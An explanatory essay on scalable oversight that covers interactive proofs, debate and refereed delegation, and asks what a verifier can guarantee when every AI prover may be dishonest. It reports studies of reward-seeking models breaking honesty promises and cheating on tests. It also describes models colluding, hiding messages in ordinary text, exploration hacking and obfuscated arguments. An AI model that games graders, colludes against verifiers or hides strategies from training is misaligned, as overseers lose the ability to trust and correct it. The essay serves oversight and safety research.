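# Verifying AI answers when every available prover may be dishonest

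## Provers, verifiers and what a guarantee promises

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor lacks the resources to check in full. Many proposed solutions have a second model criticise or argue against the first model's answer, and a person or a small program then decides which model is right. The mathematical guarantees behind these schemes usually assume that at least one of the models is honest. That assumption may fail because models that learned from similar data can make the same mistake, models that share a faulty reward can be rewarded for the same false claim, and models can collude against whoever checks them. Since 1985, theoretical computer scientists have studied what a checker can be sure of without trusting anyone else, and most of the terms used in scalable oversight come from their work.

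### The company records

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has violated. In a larger, hypothetical version of this case, the company has 10,000 records. Deciding whether a record shows a breach of the law takes an expert's judgement, which no formula can replace. The model reads all the records and gives a single verdict on whether the company broke the law. The person who must rely on that verdict can pay for only about 100 expert judgements.

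Suppose first that a single breach is enough to make the firm an offender. A report of a breach is then far easier to check than a report that the firm is clean. If the model reports a breach, it can name record 6,412, and an expert can settle the matter by reading that record. If the model reports that the firm is clean, that claim covers all 10,000 records, and an expert who reads 100 of them at random has a 99 percent chance of missing a single breach. If the firm instead counts as an offender only when at least 5 percent of its records show a breach, the same sample is far more likely to expose an offender. The amount of checking needed therefore depends on the exact claim as well as the number of records.

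In the theory, the expert is an *oracle*, a source of answers that the parties can query but cannot inspect. A laboratory test or a large database can also be an oracle.

### Completeness and soundness

The model in this example is a *prover*, a capable but untrusted system that makes a claim and tries to get it accepted. The person with the budget of 100 judgements is the *verifier*, the weaker but trusted party that accepts or rejects the claim. A verifier can also be a program or a small model.

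The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985). The usual theory of efficient proofs at the time dealt with proofs that can be written down in a book. The paper aimed to capture proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can interrupt with questions at the crucial points. The lecturer only has to answer the questions that come up, while a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance. The paper called this model an interactive proof system. László Babai independently developed a similar model, in which the prover sees all of the verifier's coin tosses.

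An interactive proof must have two properties, which Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define as follows:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, there exists a prover strategy, the "honest" one, that makes the verifier accept with probability 1. (The 1985 definition allowed a very small chance of failure.)
- Soundness: if the claim is false, then for every prover strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ. The number δ is the *soundness error*.

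Here, an "honest" prover is one that follows the protocol on a true claim, whatever its motives. "Cheating" doesn't imply intent either, so "every prover strategy" covers both a prover that lies deliberately and a model that misread record 6,412 by mistake.

The example that Goldwasser and her co-authors used in 1985 shows how a verifier can test a prover much stronger than itself. It concerns squares in the arithmetic of remainders. If a number shares no factor with 15, its square always leaves a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 15, so 2 is not a square in this arithmetic. Nobody in 1985 knew an efficient way to tell squares from non-squares for a very large divisor whose prime factors are secret. Suppose a prover claims that some number y is not a square. The verifier picks a random number r and secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover r², and on tails it sends y times r².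 The prover has to say whether the coin landed heads or tails.

If the claim is true, r² is a square and y times r² is not, so a prover that can recognise squares names the toss correctly every time. If the claim is false, both messages are random squares with the same distribution, so the message reveals nothing about the toss. The prover can then only guess, however much intelligence or computing power it has, and it is right half the time. The probability that a cheating prover names 20 tosses in a row correctly is below one in a million.

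In the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out that the verifier only has to trust the randomness of its own coins. It need not trust the machine it is interacting with, or even know that machine's program. However, the definition does not guarantee that every kind of claim has such a test. The trick with y works because squares have algebraic structure, whereas an expert's opinions on different company records may have no mathematical relation to each other.

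### Repeating a protocol

If a cheating prover can succeed by guessing a coin flip, the soundness error is 1/2, and many protocols start with an error of about that size. Guan and colleagues state their main theorem with an error of 1/3. That is a poor guarantee on its own, because a prover that could retry after each rejection would get a false claim through in about three attempts on average.

The verifier can reduce this error by running the protocol k times with fresh random coins and accepting only if every run ends in acceptance. A false claim is accepted in the first run with probability at most 1/3. The same limit applies to each later run, because the bound holds for every prover, including one that remembers all earlier runs. The chance that a false claim is accepted in all k runs is therefore at most (1/3)^k. Ten runs bring the error down to 1 in 59,049. Twenty-six runs bring it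 below 2^-40, about one in a trillion, the level Guan and colleagues chose for an experiment with their own protocol. An honest prover with a true claim passes every run, so repetition never causes the verifier to reject it. For protocols in which even an honest prover sometimes fails, Goldwasser and colleagues have the verifier take a majority vote of the runs instead.

Each additional run takes more of the verifier's effort. With a limit of 100 expert judgements, the verifier can complete ten runs if each uses 10 judgements, but only three if each uses 30, in which case the error falls only to 1/27. Chen and colleagues run the copies side by side, which keeps the number of rounds the same but still multiplies the verifier's running time by the number of copies.

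When a sound protocol is run ten times, the error probabilities multiply because the verifier controls the coins and tosses new ones for each run. This doesn't hold for the opinions of ten models. If each model gives a wrong verdict on a third of all firms, the chance that all ten are wrong about a given firm isn't necessarily (1/3)^10, because they may all be wrong about the same firms. Repetition also doesn't reduce errors unrelated to the coins. An expert who misreads record 6,412 will probably misread it in every run.

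The soundness error δ is the probability that a false claim gets accepted, which is different from the probability that an accepted claim is false. If every available prover submits only false claims, then every accepted claim is false, however small δ is. A smaller δ makes such acceptances rarer. With δ at 2^-40, a million false claims would together have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of producing even one acceptance.

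### Provers with unlimited and limited computing power

The coin test works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, a guarantee called *statistical soundness*. Many practical protocols offer only *computational soundness*, which holds against provers that cannot break a stated cryptographic assumption. Chen and colleagues follow the convention of calling computationally sound protocols "arguments" and reserving "proofs" for statistically sound ones.

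A commitment is one place where the assumption is needed. Suppose the model has written down a yes or no for each of the 10,000 records, and the verifier needs those answers locked in before it asks about any of them. The full list may be too long for the verifier to receive and store, so the model computes a short fingerprint of it with a hash function and sends only that. Later, when the verifier names a few records, the model reveals its answers for them along with data showing that they match the fingerprint. This works as long as the model cannot find two different lists with the same fingerprint. If it can, it may wait for the question and then choose which answer to reveal.

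In exchange, the verifier gains efficiency. For one class of computations, Chen and colleagues give a statistically sound protocol whose number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation, and a computationally sound one that needs only a constant number of rounds.

That bargain looked safer when the prover was an ordinary computer. Here the prover is a strong AI system, and such systems have become good at breaking these assumptions. Guan and colleagues point to recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. If those results hold, they also yield a subexponential algorithm (one whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially) for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, whose difficulty protects much internet traffic. In a joint statement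 on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. None of this shows that the hash functions behind commitments have been broken. But a verifier who relies on a computational guarantee has to ask whether its assumption still holds against the newest models, including ones that only their developers have seen.

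### "For every prover" and "if one prover is honest"

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, applied this idea to AI oversight. They made a human the verifier and two strong models the provers, and had the models argue against each other to win the human judge over. The mathematics of rival provers was older. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Chandra and colleagues had studied it in 1981, and Feige and Kilian had proved stronger results in 1997. Irving and colleagues contributed the application to training AI and a comparison between debate and checking a single answer. A judge with modest computing power who checks a single answer unaided can handle problems in NP, those whose solutions are easy to check. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger, which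 includes finding the winning side in a turn-limited game of Go. They offered this as an analogy. For human judges and real models, they wrote, everything depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and whether that is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

The promise made by debate has a different logical form from soundness. Written out, the two kinds of guarantee are:

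- For every false claim and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ.
- For every claim and every pair of provers of which at least one is honest, the verifier reaches the right verdict.

The second statement guarantees nothing if both provers are dishonest, because its condition is then not met. In the records example, an honest opponent would answer a false claim that the firm is clean by pointing to record 6,412, and one expert judgement would settle the dispute. If both models report that the firm is clean, there is no dispute to judge. The verifier may still get the right answer, but no theorem guarantees it. Guan and colleagues object to the condition because, they argue, oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model deserves trust.

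The first statement has no such gap. In a protocol built for a single prover, it also covers collusion, because several models that pool everything they know amount to one prover, and the bound holds for every prover. Even if all the available models are dishonest, a sound protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most δ.

A protocol cannot make the models useful. If a protocol delivered the right verdict on the 10,000 records however its provers behaved, it would work even with provers that sent only blank messages. The verifier can write blank messages itself, so it could run the whole protocol alone and reach the verdict within its 100 judgements. Any protocol that gets real help from a prover must therefore fail to produce an answer when that help does not come. This is why completeness guarantees only that a successful strategy exists, not that a model will use it.

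A rejection carries less information than an acceptance. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their definition is one-sided: when a claim is false, the prover has no duty to convince the verifier of the opposite. If the verifier rejects "the firm is clean", the firm may have broken the law, or it may be clean and the model may have refused to cooperate. To get a definite answer either way, the verifier needs a sound protocol for each verdict, and with unwilling provers it may accept neither.

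Schemes for checking AI answers differ mainly in what they ask the verifier to take on trust. Applied to the company records, the main conditions are these:

- An honest opponent. At least one model will point to the guilty record when another denies that it exists.
- Independent errors. Several models read the records, and they do not all overlook the same breach.
- Effective rewards. The models' training or payment makes a true report the most profitable one, and the models respond to that.
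- Isolation. Each model answers without learning what the verifier asked the others. This is a condition on the machines and the channels between them, so the verifier can try to enforce it without knowing anything about the models' aims.
- Nothing beyond a correct verifier. The checking procedure, the random coins and the expert's judgements all have to be right, and the provers may do whatever they like.

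## Shared error, shared incentive and collusion

Suppose two models each read the company's 10,000 records and both report that the firm is clean, although record 6,412 shows a breach. The verifier sees two matching reports and cannot tell from them why they match. There are three possible reasons:

- Shared error: several models make the same mistake, with no intent to deceive.
- Shared incentive: each of several models is better off if the verifier accepts the same falsehood, whether or not they coordinate.
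- Collusion: several models act on a joint strategy against the verifier, which they form by communicating or by predicting one another.

To tell error, incentive and collusion apart, we can imagine changing what a model knows or expects. If a model would have reported the breach had someone corrected its misunderstanding of the law, its false report was an error. If it knew the law and would report "clean" whatever it expected the other model to do, an incentive is enough to explain the lie. A colluding model typically lies because it expects the other to back it up. The categories can overlap because a shared incentive is often the motive for collusion.

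### Four test cases

The verifier might try to fix the problem by training the models on different data, rewarding each for exposing the other, or banning communication between them. Whether any of these works depends on why the models agree.

Suppose two models learned the law from the same textbook, which wrongly says that small payments to officials need no disclosure. Record 6,412 logs such a payment, and both models pass over it. Training one of them on a different textbook would help, provided the new book doesn't repeat the mistake. That may be hard to arrange, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Rewarding each model for exposing the other does little, because both treat the payment as exempt from disclosure. At most, the reward encourages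 a closer search, which helps only if the models can find the correct law. Banning communication between the models doesn't help, because both had the error before they opened the records.

Now suppose that both models know the law and have noticed the breach, but the same grader, an automated process that scores a model's outputs, marks down any report that accuses a client. Both models have learned to write "clean". A different grader might change that, but new textbooks won't, because the models already know the law. Banning communication won't help either, since each model would write the same report if the other did not exist. Rewarding each model for exposing the other can work, because it changes the incentive to lie. The reward has to be larger than the marks the model loses, and someone other than the faulty grader has to decide whether the exposure is correct. If a model names record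 6,412, one expert judgement is enough to decide this.

Two models might instead exchange messages before the review and agree to leave out record 6,412. Training them on different data does little to prevent this, because both models know the truth and can communicate. A ban on communication helps if it is complete and starts before they agree, but a complete ban is difficult to achieve. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites experiments in which language models hid secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Rewarding models for exposing the pact gives each of them a reason to break it. Competition authorities use this method against cartels. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing a price cartel to the European Commission. The paper proposes a similar scheme for AI agents,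 with larger rewards for earlier reports. The scheme fails if the models gain more from the joint lie than from the reward, and researchers dispute how far such measures can prevent collusion.

The hardest case involves two copies of one model that never communicate. Each copy can reason that the other faces the same question and will answer the same way. Suppose an accepted lie earns each copy 3 points. If only one copy reports the lie, it earns a bounty of 4 and the other gets nothing. If both report it, they split the bounty and get 2 each.

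A model that treats its partner's choice as fixed should report the breach, because reporting earns it 4 points instead of 3 if the partner lies, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner also reports. But a copy that expects its twin to make the same choice compares only the two matching outcomes. It lies, because each copy gets 3 points if both lie and 2 if both report. Philosophers call this the twin prisoner's dilemma and disagree about which way of reasoning is rational. The verifier can avoid the dispute by giving 4 points to every copy that reports the breach, whatever its twin does, so that reporting earns more under both ways of reasoning.

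Banning communication doesn't help against the copies, because they don't exchange messages. Training one of them on different data may help by making its choices harder for the other to predict, but not if "clean" is the obvious lie for any model in that position.

Economists call collusion without direct communication "tacit". Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which independent pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. This suggests that tacit collusion is more than a theoretical worry. However, those programs competed over many rounds and could react to each other's prices. Two copies that each file a single report would have to coordinate by reasoning alone, which is a different ability.

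| Case | Failure | Different training data | Reward for exposing the other | Ban on communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong textbook | Shared error | Helps if the new data lacks the mistake | Little help | No help |
| Same faulty grader | Shared incentive | Little help while the grader stays | Helps if it outweighs the grader's marks and another judge awards it | No help |
| Lie agreed beforehand | Collusion | Little help | Helps if breaking the pact pays more than keeping it | Helps if complete and early enough |
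| Copies that predict each other | Collusion | Helps if it makes them hard to predict | Helps if joint truth pays more than the joint lie | No help |

### How training could create a shared incentive

Two models from different developers can end up in the same position as the pair with the faulty grader. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. A coding model can score well by writing correct programs or by working out what the grader checks and supplying exactly that. As long as the grader rewards only correct programs, both habits earn the same score, so training doesn't favour the first. If the grader has a blind spot, the second habit can earn a high score for an incorrect program. Similarly, if two companies' graders both favour reassuring legal reports, a model from each company may gain from the same false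 "clean".

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second habit *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader here can also be an evaluator who tests the model or a monitor that watches it in use.

Two reward-seeking models share an incentive to deceive only when the same falsehood earns both of them reward. If a grader instead rewards each model for refuting the other, they have opposite interests, and a debate between them might work well.

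### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend can behave identically, so observing their behaviour may not distinguish them. Researchers at Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions of the facts. In one version, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code the way its documents say the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference above the users'.

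The researchers trained the beliefs into the models because a model that read them in a prompt might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They also set the grader against another authority each time, because otherwise a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and a helpful model would then look like a reward-seeker. To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

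Højmark and colleagues then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another experiment made a model choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87 percent of runs after learning from documents that described a grader that rewards task completion, and in 9 percent after learning from documents that described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it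 learned from any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model behave better.

Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The increase over the o3 run may not occur in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt published on 4 December, applied the approach to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning. It differs from o3 in many ways, so we can't tell from the null result which difference matters.

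The variety of training tasks may be one factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for what makes a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts. If the attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 100,000 chances to earn reward. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it has only 1,000. In both cases, the habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all million attempts. The argument holds only if what a model learns about graders on one task carries over to others. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, leads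 to a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

Variety could also favour good habits, since trying to do what the user wants works across many tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training may favour, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. One reason it gives is that some training techniques can help a model with the intended motives score almost as well.

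Neither the o3 experiments nor the Apollo framework shows that deployed models share a goal of deceiving their overseers. Højmark and colleagues studied unfinished models without safety training, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They measured how single models respond to a grader, not whether two models would support each other's lies. The late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded, which suggests sensitivity to reward more than a fixed aim to deceive. The framework predicts which strategies training favours, but a model can seek reward without gaining from the same falsehood as another model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code or playing down problems, but it describes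 this misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent".

### Assuming that every prover is dishonest

A protocol designer might assume that all the models are dishonest for much the same reason that cryptographers assume a strong eavesdropper. A cryptographer designing a cipher supposes that the attacker knows the algorithm, intercepts every message and uses the best attack available within stated limits. The cryptographer needn't believe that such an attacker is listening. A cipher that withstands this attacker also withstands every weaker one, so the cryptographer doesn't have to find out who is actually there.

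Likewise, a verifier can't tell from the two "clean" reports which failure is present, and so can't tell which remedy in the table to use. With a sound single-prover protocol, the verifier doesn't need to know, because the guarantee holds whether the models share a textbook, share a grader or are colluding. The protocol still depends on the expert, who may have learned from the same wrong textbook.

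Critics can object that this approach ignores useful evidence. Suppose tests on known offenders show that one model misses a breach at 10 percent of them, and that two models both miss it at only 3 percent. Adding the second model would then catch most of the offenders that the first one misses. A worst-case analysis assumes no benefit from the second model, because the two might always lie together. This caution can lead a verifier to reject a scheme that needs few resources and would have worked, or to spend resources on a protocol that handles fewer kinds of claim. The failed replication on Olmo 3 strengthens the objection, because it suggests that some models lack at least one source of shared incentives.

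The usual reply is that evidence about a model's honesty may not hold once conditions change. The copy of the late o3 checkpoint that believed the grader rewards honesty kept its promise in 91 percent of runs, while the copy with the opposite belief kept it in 13 percent. An evaluator who tested only the first copy would have missed the difference. A model that seeks reward may do well on a test of honesty because it is a test, so a good score doesn't establish how the model will behave when lying is rewarded. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Apollo Research has made evaluations of current models its second priority because, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

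This reply is strongest when the stakes are high and the models are new, or when training gives them many chances to find a weakness in the checker. A failure that was rare in testing can become common if training rewards it. The reply is weaker when the verifier has recent evidence about the same models on the same kind of task and can tolerate an occasional mistake. It also helps little where nobody has a sound protocol for the claim, because the verifier must then either rely on evidence about the models or do without their answer.

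## Protocols that need one honest prover

If at least one prover is honest, a verifier can check answers with very little work, even without knowing which prover it is. Cryptographers first used this assumption to check programs they paid to run on untrusted servers, and AI safety researchers later applied it to questions that need human judgement.

### Two servers and a referee

Suppose the law limits a company's total payments of a certain kind, and a program can compute that total from the company's records in 2^20 (1,048,576) steps. The verifier has the program but can run only a few steps of it, so it pays two servers to run the whole program. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, gave a protocol that finds the correct output if at least one server is honest. They call the approach refereed delegation because the verifier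 acts as a referee when the servers disagree.

A program's *state* is everything in its memory at a given moment. The protocol works as follows:

1. Both servers run the program, keep a record of its states and report the output. If the outputs match, the referee accepts.
2. If the outputs differ, each server commits to its final state by sending a short fingerprint of it. The servers agree on the state at step 0 and disagree on the state at step 1,048,576.
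3. The referee asks both for a fingerprint of the state after step 524,288. If the two match, the referee searches the second half of the program. If they differ, it searches the first half.
4. The referee keeps halving the range. After 20 halvings a single step remains, and the servers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it.
5. A server sends the few pieces of memory that this step uses, with data showing that they match the agreed fingerprint. The referee runs the step and rejects any server that reported a different result.

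The referee runs only one of the program's million steps. According to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the program's length and the state's size, so doubling the program's length adds just one more halving of the disputed steps.

An honest server can't lose this dispute. It always reports true states, so any state that both servers agree on must be true. When the referee runs the disputed step from a true state, it gets the honest server's result. The soundness guarantee is therefore that the referee rejects a false output if at least one server follows the protocol. The argument also assumes that nobody can forge the fingerprints.

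For some computations, the same assumption can replace cryptography. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011), by the same three researchers, gives a one-round protocol with statistical soundness for computations that split well into parallel parts. At the time, every known one-round protocol with a single server was only computationally sound.

Refereed delegation is also practical. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted it to neural network training. Their referee finds the disputed training step, then the disputed operation within that step, and reruns only that operation. They report that the whole process takes less than ten times as much computation as the original task, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof from one untrusted server. Honest servers can still disagree because different chips may add the same numbers in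 a different order and round the results differently, so the team wrote software that fixes the order. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of Canetti and colleagues' protocols is used commercially in an application where the provers compete and the protocol gives them a reason to be truthful.

### When both servers lie

Suppose the payments add up to 1.2 million euros, the legal limit is 1 million, and record 6,412 accounts for 300,000. If both servers leave out that record, both report 900,000. Because the outputs match, there is no dispute, and the referee accepts the false total without checking any steps. Repeating the protocol doesn't help if both servers give the same false total again.

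Servers that disagree can also mislead the referee. Suppose both servers drop the payment at step 1,000 and report the same false states until step 699,999. At step 700,000, server B puts the payment back, and it later reports the true total of 1.2 million. Server A runs every step after 1,000 correctly and reports 900,000.

The referee first compares the states after step 524,288. They match, so it searches the second half and narrows the disagreement to step 700,000. Starting from the agreed state, which lacks the payment, it runs that step and gets A's result. It rejects B and accepts 900,000. It never checks step 1,000, because the servers still agree after that step.

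Server B lost despite having the right answer because it had earlier confirmed a false state as correct, and so hadn't followed the protocol throughout. Two models that share an early mistake could produce the same outcome without any intent to deceive, and the referee would reject the one that corrects itself halfway.

Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If several dishonest servers all report different outputs, their protocol exposes all but one and then accepts the last one's wrong output. Random spot checks would add little, because a referee that also checked 100 random steps would check step 1,000 only about once in 10,000 attempts. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) tries to prevent the joint lie with a large reward for a server that exposes it.

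### Why debate reaches PSPACE

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two models, usually called Alice and Bob, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The game is zero-sum, and each model decides where to look for errors in the other's argument.

Counting prime numbers shows how this helps a weak judge. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to count them all. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 15 below 50 and 10 from 50 to 99, so Alice must give a false figure for at least one half to reach 26. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 49 is prime, and the judge can see that 49 is 7 times 7.

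For numbers up to 2^100, a full count is infeasible, but the debate needs only about 100 splits. The same method works for a program that runs for 2^100 steps, as long as its state stays small enough to describe. This is why debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

The formal proof uses a chain of alternating conditions. The answer is yes if Alice can make an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she can make a further statement, and so on, after which the judge finds for Alice. The judge cannot examine every reply and sees only the one Bob makes, which can stand in for the others only if it is his best. The theorem therefore needs an honest opponent, or at least one that plays to win. If Bob also says 26, or attacks a half that Alice counted correctly, the false count goes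 uncorrected.

The rules allow both models to open with the same answer. Irving and colleagues wanted this because requiring the models to disagree would force one of them to argue for something false.

### Less work for the debaters and the judge

The PSPACE theorem places no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

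In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole computation, including a prediction of each human judgement it needs. Bob picks one step that he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. For the company records, Alice would list 10,000 verdicts, Bob would dispute the one for record 6,412, and an expert would read that record. The proof uses cross-examination, in which the parties can question separate copies of a debater.

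The table gives the bounds up to constant factors. T is the number of steps in the task, S the memory it uses, and l the length of one question to a human.

| Setting | Honest debater's work | Verifier's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans always give the same answer | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| The same, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Human answers vary at random, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

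K measures how sensitive the result is to human opinion. If the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" on the whole task shifts by at most K points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

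A constant number of judgements can still be very large. The published protocol for varying answers requires 192d² log 100 samples of the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. With K equal to 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million judgements. The constants are there to make the proof work, and a usable version would need far smaller ones.

For that protocol, the two guarantees are:

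- Completeness: if the claim is true, the honest Alice gets it accepted with probability at least 3/5, against every possible Bob.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, every possible Alice gets it accepted with probability at most 2/5, against the honest Bob.

The last four words of the soundness line specify an honest opponent. "Every possible" applies to only one debater at a time, so neither line covers a dishonest Alice facing a dishonest Bob. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the debate run without human judges, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob says nothing about record 6,412, the user accepts the false report.

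### Can training make honesty the winning move?

Defenders of debate can reply that training should produce an honest Bob, so nobody has to assume one. Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 point and the loser loses 1. If Alice and Bob both report that the firm is clean, the judge has no reason to prefer either, and each scores 0 on average. If Bob names record 6,412 instead, Bob gets 1 point. The joint lie therefore isn't a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The two scores always add up to zero, so no agreement between the players can raise both.

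This is a good answer to the faulty grader that marks down every accusation, provided the debate's judge doesn't share the fault. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both seem honest, but warned that this would let the models collude on lies that sound consistent.

The reply is weaker against shared error, because neither model then sees that record 6,412 would win the debate. Even for models that know the truth, the argument assumes perfect play, which training only approximates. Irving and colleagues hoped that models near the equilibrium would also try to be honest, but called this "far from a solid argument". They also described how training could go in circles. Both models become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

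The reply also assumes that the models try to win. A strongly reward-seeking model fits this assumption rather well because it has no reason to give up points, but a model with other aims might accept a lower score to hide a fact from the judge.

### The debate safety case

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked out what a developer would need to show to rely on this reply. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

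1. Training has brought the models to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction small.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The idea that training produces honesty depends heavily on the first claim. Training reaches a local equilibrium when it stops finding improvements for either model. At an approximate global equilibrium, neither model could do much better by switching to another strategy, including ones it has never tried. Two models that keep quiet about the same flaws could be at a local equilibrium without being near a global one.

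Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If Bob names the guilty record in one debate out of a thousand, Bob wins that debate and training makes the behaviour more common, but if Bob never names it, training has no win to reinforce. Buhl and colleagues use the term *exploration hacking* for models that avoid a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it, for example by never using a good counterargument that they want to keep from humans.

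To rule this out, a developer needs exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get robust ones, and the sketch calls this "a major gap". One proposal is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's score barely falls, that is some evidence that Alice wasn't holding back. However, the score would also stay high if Bob were holding back, so the test needs Bob to try to win. Another is to draw many answers from a model the developer already trusts and use the best of them to estimate how much more reward the debaters could gain.

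Buhl, commenting online as marie db, replied to a concern that debaters might collude to deceive the judge. She shared the concern and wrote that the exploration guarantees are meant to address it. A debater that deliberately omits a flaw could get more reward by mentioning it, so evidence that no such gains remain would count against collusion. She added that the sketch only loosely describes ways to get this evidence and that they might all fail. She also worried that the debaters might collude with the judge, which in the sketch is a model trained to imitate people. The sketch barely covers this risk, but she suggested that a much less capable judge might be unable to collude.

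Buhl and colleagues give no evidence for their claim that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium, and they describe it as "mostly a hunch". In the online version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, they conclude that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

The reply therefore replaces an assumption about a model's honesty with a claim about how its training went. A developer that controls the training can at least look for evidence for that claim, but a verifier that gets its models from someone else has to trust the developer.

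### When an honest opponent can't find the flaw

An honest opponent may know that a claim is false and still be unable to show where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were people. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

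Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without finding out where the factors lie. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust such arguments, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

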